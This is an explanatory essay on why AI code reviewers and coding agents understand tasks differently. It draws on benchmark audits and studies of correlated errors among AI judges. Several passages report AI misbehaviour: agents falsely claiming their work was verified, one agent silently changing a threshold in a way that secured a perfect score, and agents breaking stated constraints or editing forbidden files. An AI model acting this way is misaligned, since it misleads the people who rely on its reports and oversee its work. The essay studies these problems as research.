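# When an AI agent and its AI reviewer understand the task differently

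## What it means for an agent and its reviewer to understand a task differently

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. In software, it reads and edits files, runs the program and its tests, and reports back when it considers the job finished. A second AI model, the reviewer, often judges the work before anyone uses it. The task is whatever the user, a person or an organisation, intended, and each model acts on its own understanding of that intention. These understandings can differ because the agent and the reviewer usually read different material. The reviewer may then object to work that is right or accept work that is wrong, and using a more capable model in either role would not necessarily prevent these errors.

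Most of the evidence comes from code review, the long-standing practice in which programmers check each other's changes before adding them to shared code. Programmers usually submit changes for review in a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* describes as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch (a working copy of the code) into another. A pull request includes a written description, the results of automated checks, and the diff, which lists the lines that the change adds and removes. Reviewers comment on the diff, the author responds, and eventually someone merges the change or drops it.

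Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 47% of respondents to a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The survey drew 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished it. The results call for some caution because CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. The 47% is also a share of respondents, not of code, so a company that lets agents review one small project counts as much as one that lets them review everything. In the same survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it.

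Counts of actual pull requests are lower. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests on public GitHub from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 and found at least one AI review on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The same product wrote and reviewed the code in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269; a few thousand pull requests had both kinds of review. These counts are lower bounds because the method catches only agents and reviewers that leave a recognisable signature. Better-known projects seem to use AI review more. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and found that 61% got no review. Of the rest, 59% had only AI reviewers, 31% had AI and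 human reviewers, and 10% had only humans, so roughly 35% of the whole set had an AI review.

The share of GitHub pull requests that began with an agent's draft rose from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40% in September, according to GitHub figures reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). OpenAI already runs automatic review on every pull request, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic runs it on nearly every pull request but leaves approval to a human, according to its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*.

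### One request, from intention to verdict

An invented example shows where the two understandings differ. A librarian at a small public library wants members to be able to download a list of the books they have borrowed, because every January some of them ask the front desk for one. She pictures a spreadsheet. She would not want the file to include staff notes on loans ("came back wet, fine waived"), but it does not occur to her to say so. Her request reads: "Add a button to the loans page so members can download their loan history."

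The librarian's request already leaves out the file format and the staff notes. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) observes that people tend to omit what seems obvious to them, even when the request allows several reasonable readings. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) distinguishes speakers who know what they want but word it ambiguously from speakers who have not yet decided what they want, so no wording could have made their request clear. The librarian is in both positions, because she is sure about the staff notes but has never considered whether "loan history" includes books that a member still has at home.

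The agent opens the code and asks about the books still out. She answers that she wants only returned ones. She also wants no new packages (ready-made code from outside), because the library's contractor has to approve each one, and she says she will try the file on the front-desk computer, where the Polish titles must come out right. The agent does not ask which details of each loan to include. It finds an export that staff already use and copies its columns, including the notes. *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, a 2026 study, documents this habit. In its tests, when unclear instructions for operating computer systems left out the target, coding agents picked a plausible one from the surrounding context and acted on it without checking.

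Such misreadings are common in real use. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 recorded sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly pushed back against the agent. In 26.95% of these episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. One agent took "pagination" to mean infinite scrolling when the developer wanted numbered pages. In 44.10% of the misreadings, the request had left something important unspecified. These figures exclude misreadings that the developer missed or fixed without comment.

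In the library example, the agent writes about eighty lines of code and a test, then opens a pull request. The description says that the change adds a download of loan history to the members' page, with the same columns as the staff export. The librarian's three answers appear only in the conversation, which is part of the trajectory, the record of the agent's run. *Veritas* (2026) defines the trajectory as the sequence of messages and tool calls that the agent made during the attempt. In practice, it also includes the request and the results of those calls. A pull request normally contains little more than the product of the run and the agent's summary.

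OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, the instructions for a widely used AI reviewer, has it work from the diff, the guidance in the project's files, and any focus added to the review request. GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* recommends that human reviewers first understand the purpose of a change so that their feedback fits the author's intent. The library's reviewer has to infer that purpose. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and the available context together do not determine one course of action, and notes that the same request can be underspecified in one context and clear in another. The librarian's answer made "loan history" clear to the agent, but the term was still vague to the reviewer, which did not have that answer.

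The reviewer's only comment is that the history is incomplete because the code drops books that are still on loan. The librarian wanted those books left out, so the comment is a false alarm. The reviewer does not mention the staff notes, because according to the description the code should produce the same columns as the staff export, and it does. The reviewer also overlooks the text encoding, which will garble Polish letters in the old spreadsheet program at the front desk. The agent knew about the Polish titles but got the code wrong, while the reviewer didn't know they mattered. Neither knew what the librarian wanted done with the staff notes, so both made the same mistake about them.

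Researchers usually score a reviewer by recall, the share of real defects it finds, and precision, the share of its comments that point to something real. In the library example, the reviewer missed both defects and its only comment was mistaken, so it scores zero on both measures. A reviewer that comments more freely usually finds more defects but also raises more false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall for precision, and they say that many supposed issues are false alarms or come from misreading what the user intended. Both scores depend on who decides what counts as real. Someone who judged the library review from only the diff and the description might well accept the comment about missing loans, see no other defect, and give the reviewer perfect scores on both.

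### The five parts of a task frame

A task frame is a party's view of the task, and it has five parts. A task-frame mismatch is a difference between the agent's frame and the reviewer's in any of these parts. The library request can produce a mismatch in each of the five.

| Part | What it covers | Agent's view | Reviewer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The result the user wants | A list of returned books | A list of all loans |
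| Scope | What the work should and should not touch | The members' page only | The staff export as well, which has an old error in its dates |
| Constraints | Rules the work must respect | No new packages | Any well-known package is fine |
| Assumptions | What a party takes to be true without confirmation | A member has a few hundred loans at most | A member may have a hundred thousand |
| Acceptance criteria | Checkable conditions that finished work must meet | Polish titles display correctly at the front desk | The automated tests pass |

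The mismatches in goal, scope, constraints and assumptions would each lead the reviewer to make a comment that the librarian has no use for. It would ask the agent to include the current loans, repair the staff export, replace its own code with a package, and prepare the file in the background so that a huge download does not stall the site. The mismatch in acceptance criteria leads the reviewer to say nothing about a real defect. In another project, each mismatch could easily have the opposite effect. Users also do not always mind a reviewer that comments on things outside the task. Anthropic, for example, presents as a success a case in which its reviewer found an old bug that was wiping stored encryption keys, in code next to the code under review.

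*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this division. It splits a task into goal (including the requirements for completion), context and constraints, and tests what happens when one kind of information is blurred or removed. Five models attempted 48 tasks in four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with context and runs its tools, for 20,160 runs in all. Unclear goals lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Some of that fall follows from the design, since the evaluators held agents to rules that the request no longer stated. The experiment also didn't include a reviewer. But the pattern suggests that constraints are awkward for review because an agent that lacks one will usually still hand over work that looks finished, and a reviewer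 that lacks it too won't notice if the work violates it.

Two models can interpret the same instruction differently. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis*, Inguglia (2026) gave the coding agents Claude Code and Codex matching written specifications for a test that added 100 simulated black-hole signals to simulated detector noise and counted how many a search recovered. A signal counted as detected if its signal-to-noise ratio, its strength relative to the noise, exceeded 8. For the second run, the agents were told to use signals with ratios from 7 to 50. Codex followed this literally, and one signal came out at 7.97, so it got 99 detections. Claude Code raised the lower limit to 8 without reporting the change and got 100. Inguglia blames neither agent, because the instruction left the role of the threshold implicit. If one agent had reviewed the other, a reviewer with Codex's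 reading would probably have objected that Claude Code had guaranteed its own perfect score, while a reviewer with Claude Code's reading might have taken the missed signal for a fault in the search. This example covers a single instruction and agents running on different models, so it can't show how often such differences occur.

"Task-frame mismatch" is a descriptive label with no established measure. Researchers have named several related concepts. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes an instruction–verifier mismatch, in which an automatic check tests for behaviour that the instruction does not specify or rejects solutions that the instruction permits. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) studies a mismatch between a planning agent and an acting agent that interpret the state of the task differently, and cautions that consistency between them does not ensure correctness.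 Research on human teams has the older idea of shared mental models, the overlapping knowledge that lets team members coordinate. *Communication to Completion* (2025) applies this idea to AI agents and notes that alignment between them is hard to assess because most evaluations score only the outcome. None of these terms covers an agent and a reviewer that each hold a view of what the user wanted, so this research provides only indirect evidence about task-frame mismatch.

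### Other causes of a bad review

A reviewer can understand what the user wanted and still miss a defect because it is too weak to find it. Trębacz and colleagues varied how much computation their reviewer could use to look for defects that people had already confirmed, and it found fewer when it had less. The task hadn't changed, so the drop was due to reduced ability. In the library example, showing the reviewer the librarian's answers and running the review again can distinguish weakness from a different understanding of the task. If the reviewer now catches the garbled titles, it had lacked the information. It may still pass them, either because it cannot detect the problem or because it did not use the answers.

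The agent may also misreport what it did. Suppose it writes in the description that the Polish titles display correctly, but it never opened the file. The reviewer then knows the right criterion but wrongly believes that the work meets it. Tang and colleagues found inaccurate self-reports in 22.58% of their episodes, close to the share for misread intentions (an episode could fall under both). *The Verification Horizon* (2026) also distinguishes misunderstandings from false reports. Its typical evidence of a false report is a final message of "verified and passing" after a run with no verification commands. An agent can also depart from a request without misreading it. In the largest group of episodes in Tang and colleagues' study, at 38.33%, the agent violated a constraint that the developer had stated. They attributed about three quarters of these episodes to the agent not following an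 instruction it had clearly received.

Finally, a reviewer may be lenient with work that it produced or believes it produced. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* therefore suggests running the final check in a fresh context, so that the assumptions behind the code do not affect the verdict. But a fresh context also lacks the librarian's remark about the Polish titles unless someone copies it in, so this remedy can itself create a task-frame mismatch.

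## How a difference in understanding becomes a missed defect or a false alarm

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how the errors in the library review happened. In this model, a task frame is a set of requirements, each of which the finished work either meets or violates. There are three such sets: what the user requires, what the agent thinks the user requires, and what the reviewer thinks the user requires.

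What can go wrong with a requirement depends on which of the three sets contain it. In the table, a "slip" means that the agent failed to meet a requirement it knew about.

| Who holds the requirement | What can happen | In the library example |
|---|---|---|
| User, agent and reviewer | The agent may slip, and the reviewer can catch it | The loans page has a download button |
| User and reviewer | The agent leaves it out, and the reviewer can catch the omission | None, though a privacy rule in the project's files would have put the staff notes here |
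| User only | The agent leaves it out, and the reviewer sees nothing wrong | The file contains no staff notes |
| User and agent | The agent may slip, and nobody checks | Polish titles display correctly |
| Reviewer only | The reviewer raises a false alarm if the work does not meet it | The list includes books still on loan |

The agent can also add requirements of its own, and the reviewer won't flag them if it has assumed the same ones, as happened with the columns copied from the staff export.

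Real agents produce both omissions and slips. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that in 12 of 32 reviews of coding agents' work, the agent had misread the code, the requirements or the scope. In 6, the agent had broken an explicit constraint or dependency, for example by editing a forbidden file, which is the closest match to a slip.

### Four versions of one review

Suppose the user has ten requirements. The agent is unaware of two and fails to meet one of the eight it knows, so the work has three defects. The agent adds no requirements of its own. When the work violates a requirement that the reviewer thinks applies, the reviewer notices half the time. On average, then, the reviewer catches half of the defects that violate requirements it knows, and raises a false alarm for half of the unmet requirements that only it thinks apply.

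If the reviewer first forms its own reading of the request, its frame covers the slip and one of the two missed requirements. It also adds two requirements that the user never had and the work does not meet. On average, the reviewer catches one defect and raises one false alarm. If the reviewer instead copies the agent's frame, perhaps because it has only the agent's description to go on, its frame covers only the slip. It then catches half a defect on average and raises no false alarms.

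Someone could also correct both frames to match the user's intention. If they do this after the work is done, the reviewer can detect all three defects and catches 1.5 of them on average. If they do it before the work starts, the agent never makes the two omissions, so only the slip remains, and the reviewer catches it half the time.

| Reviewer's frame | Defects in the work | Caught | Left | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
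|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reading | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| Copied from the agent | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 100% | 17% |
| Both corrected after the work | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Both corrected before the work | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 50% |

The reviewer that copies the agent's understanding of the task has twice the precision of the reviewer that forms its own, but it misses more defects. A team that wanted the reviewer whose comments were less often wrong would pick the first, and that could be the right choice. The second reviewer catches half a defect more on average but raises one more false alarm, so it is better only if a missed defect harms the user more than two false alarms do.

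The two corrected versions have identical precision and recall, although one leaves three times as many defects as the other. Recall counts only defects that exist, so it doesn't measure how many a better understanding prevented. When the correction comes after the work, the agent's new understanding has no effect on what the reviewer catches and matters only once the agent starts repairs.

The correction has to come from what the user intended. If the agent and the reviewer discuss the task, whether before or after the work, and settle on the agent's eight requirements, they agree completely, but the results are the same as with the copied frame. The reviewer catches half a defect, leaves 2.5, and raises no false alarms that would suggest something is wrong.

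### Better judgement and more comments

A reviewer can also catch more defects by commenting more. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for tasks such as reading radar screens, separates two properties of an observer. Discrimination is how well the observer tells a real signal from noise. Readiness to flag (described in the theory as a criterion, or threshold) is how little evidence the observer needs before reporting a signal.

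Suppose a reviewer has 100 suspicions, of which 20 are real defects and 80 are harmless, and it reports those that seem strong enough. The strength of suspicion follows a bell curve in each group, and the curves overlap because the average for real defects is only one standard deviation higher. With a strict threshold, set at the average for real defects, the reviewer reports 10 real defects and about 13 false alarms. With a looser threshold, set at the average for harmless suspicions, it reports about 17 real defects and 40 false alarms. If the reviewer could tell the two groups apart better, so that the averages were two standard deviations apart, a threshold halfway between them would produce about 17 real defects and 13 false alarms. It would then find as many defects as it did with the looser threshold, with no more false alarms than with the strict one.

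The set model shows the same contrast. Suppose the reviewer with its own reading of the task notices every violation of that reading instead of half of them. It catches two defects and raises two false alarms, so its precision is still 50%. It still misses the third defect because its reading allows it. Correcting the reading both adds catches and removes false alarms, which improves discrimination.

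A reviewer that has copied the agent's framing of the task can easily be mistaken for a cautious one, because both make few comments and most of those are right. One way to tell them apart is to ask for every suspicion, however weak. A cautious reviewer should then report real defects it had withheld. A reviewer that has copied the agent's framing can at best report the slip every time, and will still miss the two omissions.

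Recall alone cannot show which of the two properties has changed. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 265 real code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a security flaw into programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL. A reviewer got credit only for explaining the flaw's actual cause. GPT-5.6 sol's recall fell from 55.8% to 47.5% when it was moved from a general coding harness to OpenAI's security harness. In the security harness, it missed 31 flaws that it had found in the general one, and on 21 of these it reported nothing. Claude Opus 5.5's recall instead rose in Anthropic's security harness, from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 changes that the harness completed, while its findings per change rose from 2.5 to 8.4.

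Both shifts look largely like changes in how readily the reviewer flags problems. Opus's first finding identified the flaw at most 54.6% of the time in both harnesses, so the extra catches seem to have come from longer lists. But Yang and colleagues did not measure precision, and a change in discrimination could account for part of either result. In 68% of the misses in the general harnesses, the reviewer reported something in a file that contained the flaw but blamed a different mechanism. Such a comment may also be a false alarm.

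### Why a second model may miss the same things

The reviewer with its own reading of the task covered one of the two requirements the agent had missed. In practice, the number it would cover depends on how much the two models' mistakes overlap, and language models share many of their mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%, but that baseline is low because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

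Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to grade the others' answers. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. It underrated stronger models because it rejected right answers to questions it got wrong itself. As in the set model, the judge missed errors it shared with the other model and raised false alarms when only the judge was wrong.

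In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that all nine of their AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The effect persisted when the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Their measure of similarity takes into account which wrong answers each model favours and removes agreement by chance, which can be high between accurate models. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Across 130 models, mistakes also became more alike as accuracy rose.

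The pattern holds for recent models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT, Claude and Grok judges which of two responses was better. The judges agreed with the reference labels 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. The researchers estimate that *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ* provide as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges, so these three were equivalent to about 1.4.

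In the set model, a correlation of that size would considerably reduce the number of defects the reviewer catches. Suppose the agent and the reviewer each miss a fifth of the user's requirements. If their omissions are unrelated, the reviewer covers an average of 1.6 of the two requirements the agent missed. With a correlation of 0.56, the chance that the reviewer shares a given omission rises from 20% to about 65% (0.2 + 0.56 × 0.8), so the reviewer covers only 0.7 of the two on average. If it also covers the slip, it catches an average of 0.85 defects with the correlation, compared with 1.3 without it. The figure of 0.56 comes from a different kind of judgement, so this calculation shows only the direction of the effect.

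The results on code review are consistent with this account but don't establish the cause. Yang and colleagues ran eight reviewers in general harnesses, and all eight missed the same 23 of the 265 flaws. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of flaws missed by all eight would have been less than one. Those 23 flaws may have been harder to find. The marking criteria may also have been too strict, the AI judge that applied them may have repeated its own errors, or the reviewers may have learned the same blind spots in training.

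Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, came closer to testing a requirement that only the user holds. He planted bugs in five short functions that broke only the conventions of a particular industry, then gave the code to four AI reviewers without telling them the conventions. One function broke a medical coding rule under which a code for an external cause cannot be the principal diagnosis. All four reviewers missed it in all five runs. Another function swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry. Gemini caught this in every run and the other three never did. Claude defended the swapped figures as the official rule every time. A reviewer with different knowledge therefore helped with the fuel rule but not the medical one. The tests are small, and Zietsman chose the bugs to suit the hypothesis, so the results cannot show how common either outcome is.

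Shared errors can come from a common specification as well as from shared training. In a well-known 1986 experiment, 27 human programmers separately wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to authorise a missile launch, and their programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* with 48 agent-written programs, each of which had passed 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The programs had to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, but most of the faulty ones calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than necessary. The agents may have misread the requirement or got the geometry wrong, but in either case a reviewer with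 the same idea of the right calculation would have approved the code.

Second opinions still helped in the same experiment. When Ron and colleagues let groups of three programs vote, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. However, greater independence does not always justify adding weaker reviewers. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six leading ones, the estimated number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the GPT, Claude and Grok judges reached 93.3% by themselves.

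These studies cannot show how much of the overlap comes from a shared reading of the task. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge made some of the same errors. It listed literal reading, unstated conventions and shared training among the possible causes, but its data could not separate them.

### Whether shared understanding always helps

In ordinary experience, people who understand a task alike work better together, and research on conversation and on teams largely supports this. That may seem to conflict with the argument so far, so the objection is worth testing properly.

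Clark and Brennan (1991) argue in *Grounding in Communication* that all joint activity depends on common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the participants share. People build common ground through a process Clark and Brennan call grounding, in which one person presents something and the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one of their recorded conversations, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and answers only after he confirms that this is what he asked. Grounding is complete when both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

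In this account, how well people need to understand each other depends on their purpose. Clark and Brennan describe a father who teaches his young son a game and keeps checking after the boy is satisfied that he understands. An agent may likewise understand a request well enough to start work, but checking the result takes a more exact understanding of the same words. Grounding also ends in a belief, which can be false. Speakers therefore look for positive evidence of understanding, such as an apt reply, because if they relied on the absence of objections, they would often assume an understanding that isn't there. A reviewer's silence is similarly weak evidence. In the library example, the reviewer's mistaken comment about current loans shows that it had the wrong idea of the list, but nobody could tell that from its silence about the Polish titles.

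The idea of shared mental models goes back to work such as *Shared mental models in expert team decision making* (Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse, 1993). It was meant to explain how expert teams manage with little or no discussion. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies and found a correlation of 0.38 between team performance and team cognition, meaning how a team organises and distributes its knowledge.

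That average covers more than agreement, because it combines knowledge that members hold in common with knowledge spread among members who know which of them knows what. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) also analyzed the two separately and found a correlation with performance of 0.32 for common knowledge and 0.44 for distributed knowledge. But in an update with newer studies, Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) found that common knowledge was more strongly related to performance. Within common knowledge, the 2010 correlations were 0.30 for how similar members' models were to each other and 0.34 for how closely they matched a correct model, a difference well within the margin of error.

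The research on human teams supports shared understanding and does not show that accuracy matters more, but it has limited relevance to review. Members of a surgical or sports team need to coordinate their actions, and similar expectations help them do so even when those expectations are imperfect. An agent and its reviewer have less to coordinate. The reviewer is partly there to find what the agent got wrong, and for that purpose sharing the agent's mistake is worse than understanding the task differently.

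According to *Unconfounding Common Ground*, a paper from research on conversation, an experiment on common ground must keep the information constant and vary only whether the parties share it. Otherwise, a benefit of having more information can be mistaken for a benefit of sharing it. In the set model, a reviewer that knows all ten of the user's requirements catches 1.5 of the three defects whether or not the agent knows those requirements. Similarly, if an experiment gives a reviewer the user's answers and the reviewer performs better, the result shows the value of the answers. Showing that agreement itself helps would take a further comparison.

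Copying the agent's frame still helps when the agent knows something true that the reviewer does not. The library's reviewer would have learned that the librarian wanted only returned books, and would not have raised its false alarm. It would also have learned about the Polish titles and had a chance of catching the faulty encoding. The staff notes would still have stayed in the file, because neither the agent nor the reviewer knew they were unwanted. If the agent's frame had contained everything the librarian wanted, copying it would have had no downside.

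Pooling the two frames before the work starts can leave fewer defects but add unrequested features. Suppose the reviewer has its own reading and the agent accepts everything on either list. The work now omits one of the user's requirements instead of two, so with the slip it has two defects. The reviewer catches the slip half the time, which leaves an average of 1.5 defects, compared with two when the reviewer did not share its reading. The agent also builds the two things that only the reviewer wanted. These no longer cause false alarms, because the work now includes them, but the user gets two features they did not ask for.

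## Audits of cases where the check and the task description disagreed

Several groups have examined real failures one by one to see whether the agent did the work badly or the check applied requirements the agent was never given. The checker in most of these audits was a set of automated tests or a human maintainer (someone who decides what goes into a project's code), not an AI reviewer. The audits show how often a written request leaves out something the checker requires. They are weaker evidence about AI reviewers, because people who write tests usually know more than the request contains, while an AI reviewer often reads the same request as the agent and so may miss the same requirements.

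### Tests that required more than the description

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that AI companies long used to compare coding agents. Each task comes from a problem reported to an open-source Python project and later fixed by a programmer. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix. It passes if its change makes certain tests succeed and breaks none that succeeded before. The agent can't see the tests, which come from the programmer's pull request.

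OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after engineers had screened 1,699 candidate tasks for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. It stopped reporting scores on the set in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to flawed tests and to evidence that models had seen the solutions in training. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The audit found material flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests enforced details of the original solution and so rejected many working alternatives. In 18.8%, the tests checked functions that the description did not mention. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

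One of the 138 concerns Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of it. A user reported that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes in the code that specify what kind of value a variable holds. The user gave an example, a three-line class with a text variable called `a`, and asked for the diagram to show `a : String`. The programmer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, but the report never mentions it. An agent can make the diagrams show the right types and still fail if it gives its helper another name, because the import error occurs before the tests check any diagram.

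In the set model, the function's name is a requirement that only the checker has, so the failure is a false alarm. The tests that check extra functions are harder to classify. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the original pull request fixed three reported faults in one function, but the task description covers only one. Agents often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The maintainers did want all three fixed, so the tests matched the project's needs, but they covered work that nobody had asked the agent to do.

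A model can also meet an unstated requirement because it remembers the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One task's tests need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly require. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the web framework Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Success on a task like this depends on already knowing what the tests require, so it is weak evidence of how well the model understands a request.

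The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model kept failing, which are the most likely to be flawed. If the 362 problems outside the audit were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would be 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a methods page from a research group that runs models on the benchmark, mentions an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the whole set has errors.

### A second benchmark and its repair

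OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The benchmark's public part has 731 tasks, and people had added written requirements to each description. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automatic filter picked out 286 suspect tasks. AI agents then investigated each one with access to the project's code, since nearby code can often settle what a description leaves open, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. Both counts include tasks whose tests were too weak and let incomplete work pass. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports a similar figure from Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark and found wrong verdicts in about a third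 of the SWE-Bench Pro trials it reviewed.

The newest audit, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), also repaired the tasks. It changed or removed 480 of the 731, or 66%. In 247 cases the fault lay in the grading software or the computing environment. The tests disagreed with the instruction in only 156 cases, or 21% of the benchmark. They required something the instruction did not state in 141 of these and contradicted it in 15. Even 21% may be high, because 94 of the 119 unstated requirements that the team repaired came from a final pass that mostly added exact values, names or orderings the tests already enforced, and agents might have guessed some of those. *CodeAssay* (2026) found the same kind of fault elsewhere, listing 28 programming tasks whose tests required behaviour that the description left out.

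One repaired task comes from Vuls, a program that scans computers for vulnerable software. The agent has to list the applications on a Mac and, if an application's name is unreadable, use its directory's name instead. Two agent set-ups did this and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the original programmer's code removes the ".app" ending. Dan and colleagues kept the test and changed the instruction to say that the ending should be removed and to clarify how to handle unreadable fields. No set-up had solved the task before the repair, but all five systems they ran afterwards passed.

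Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had not been solved by any earlier set-up, and all the frontier systems now solve 15. This resembles the case in the set model where the correction comes before the work. However, the team had also changed the grading software and ran some different models, so the repairs may not account for all of the improvement.

Hindsight affects all of these audits. An engineer who has the tests and the original solution open can easily spot what a description lacks, but may also count as missing something that a careful newcomer would have worked out from the code. Dan and colleagues partly addressed this. For each repair that came out of the engineers' review, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution wrote the code from the new text alone, and the repair was kept only if that code passed. This shows that the new text was sufficient,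 but the old text may have been sufficient too.

### An AI judge on the same tasks

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with the tests in SWE-bench Verified. One model read the problem report, explored the project's code and wrote a weighted list of criteria. A second model then scored each proposed change against the criteria, using only the report and the diff. Across 7,291 changes from fifteen agent systems, the scores agreed fairly well with the tests. When one change passed and another failed on the same task, the judge scored the passing one higher about 83% of the time.

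Some of the disagreements were about what the task required. In one Django task, the bug report describes a crash when someone enters an out-of-range year. Thirteen of the fifteen systems added the new error to the code that already handled malformed dates. The judge gave nine of these changes a perfect score, but all fifteen systems failed because the tests require the exact text "0-0-0", which the bug report doesn't mention. The judge had read the same bug report as the agents, so it didn't know about this requirement either. If Django's maintainers cared about that text, an AI reviewer in the judge's position would have approved nine defective changes; otherwise, the reviewer would have been right and the tests wrong.

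In another Django task, the judge caught an error that the tests missed. The task was to stop one kind of sorting rule from affecting how a database query groups its results. The change also removed the effect of sorting rules that the programmer had written explicitly. It passed every designated test, but the judge marked it as failing a criterion that explicit sorting must keep its effect. The change scored 0.083, against 0.958 for the original fix, but most of that difference came from other criteria. Some of these were false alarms, either because the judge's side had made up a requirement to use the original programmer's method or because the judge marked a criterion unmet although the change had preserved the behaviour in question.

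Other disagreements had nothing to do with how anyone understood the task. Four changes to a default file permission had the same effect, and none included other edits. Using identical criteria, the judge scored three of them 0.76 and the fourth 0.24. Someone who audited only the fourth verdict might easily have blamed it on a different reading of the request. Gerek and colleagues chose their cases to show how disagreements arise and do not estimate how common each cause is.

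### Changes that passed the tests and that people would not merge

Tests can also cover less than a project requires. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, covers 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff examined 15 of its changes and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked adequate documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, two had other weaknesses in the code, and one had a fault in its core functionality. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four.

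Apart from the one functional fault, these are failures to meet project standards, which the requests said little about. One request asked for a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji. It specified the function's arguments and linked to related code, but did not mention documentation or formatting. The agent could have inferred many of the unstated rules from the rest of the project. The judges were METR employees, not maintainers, and four passing changes are too few to give reliable percentages.

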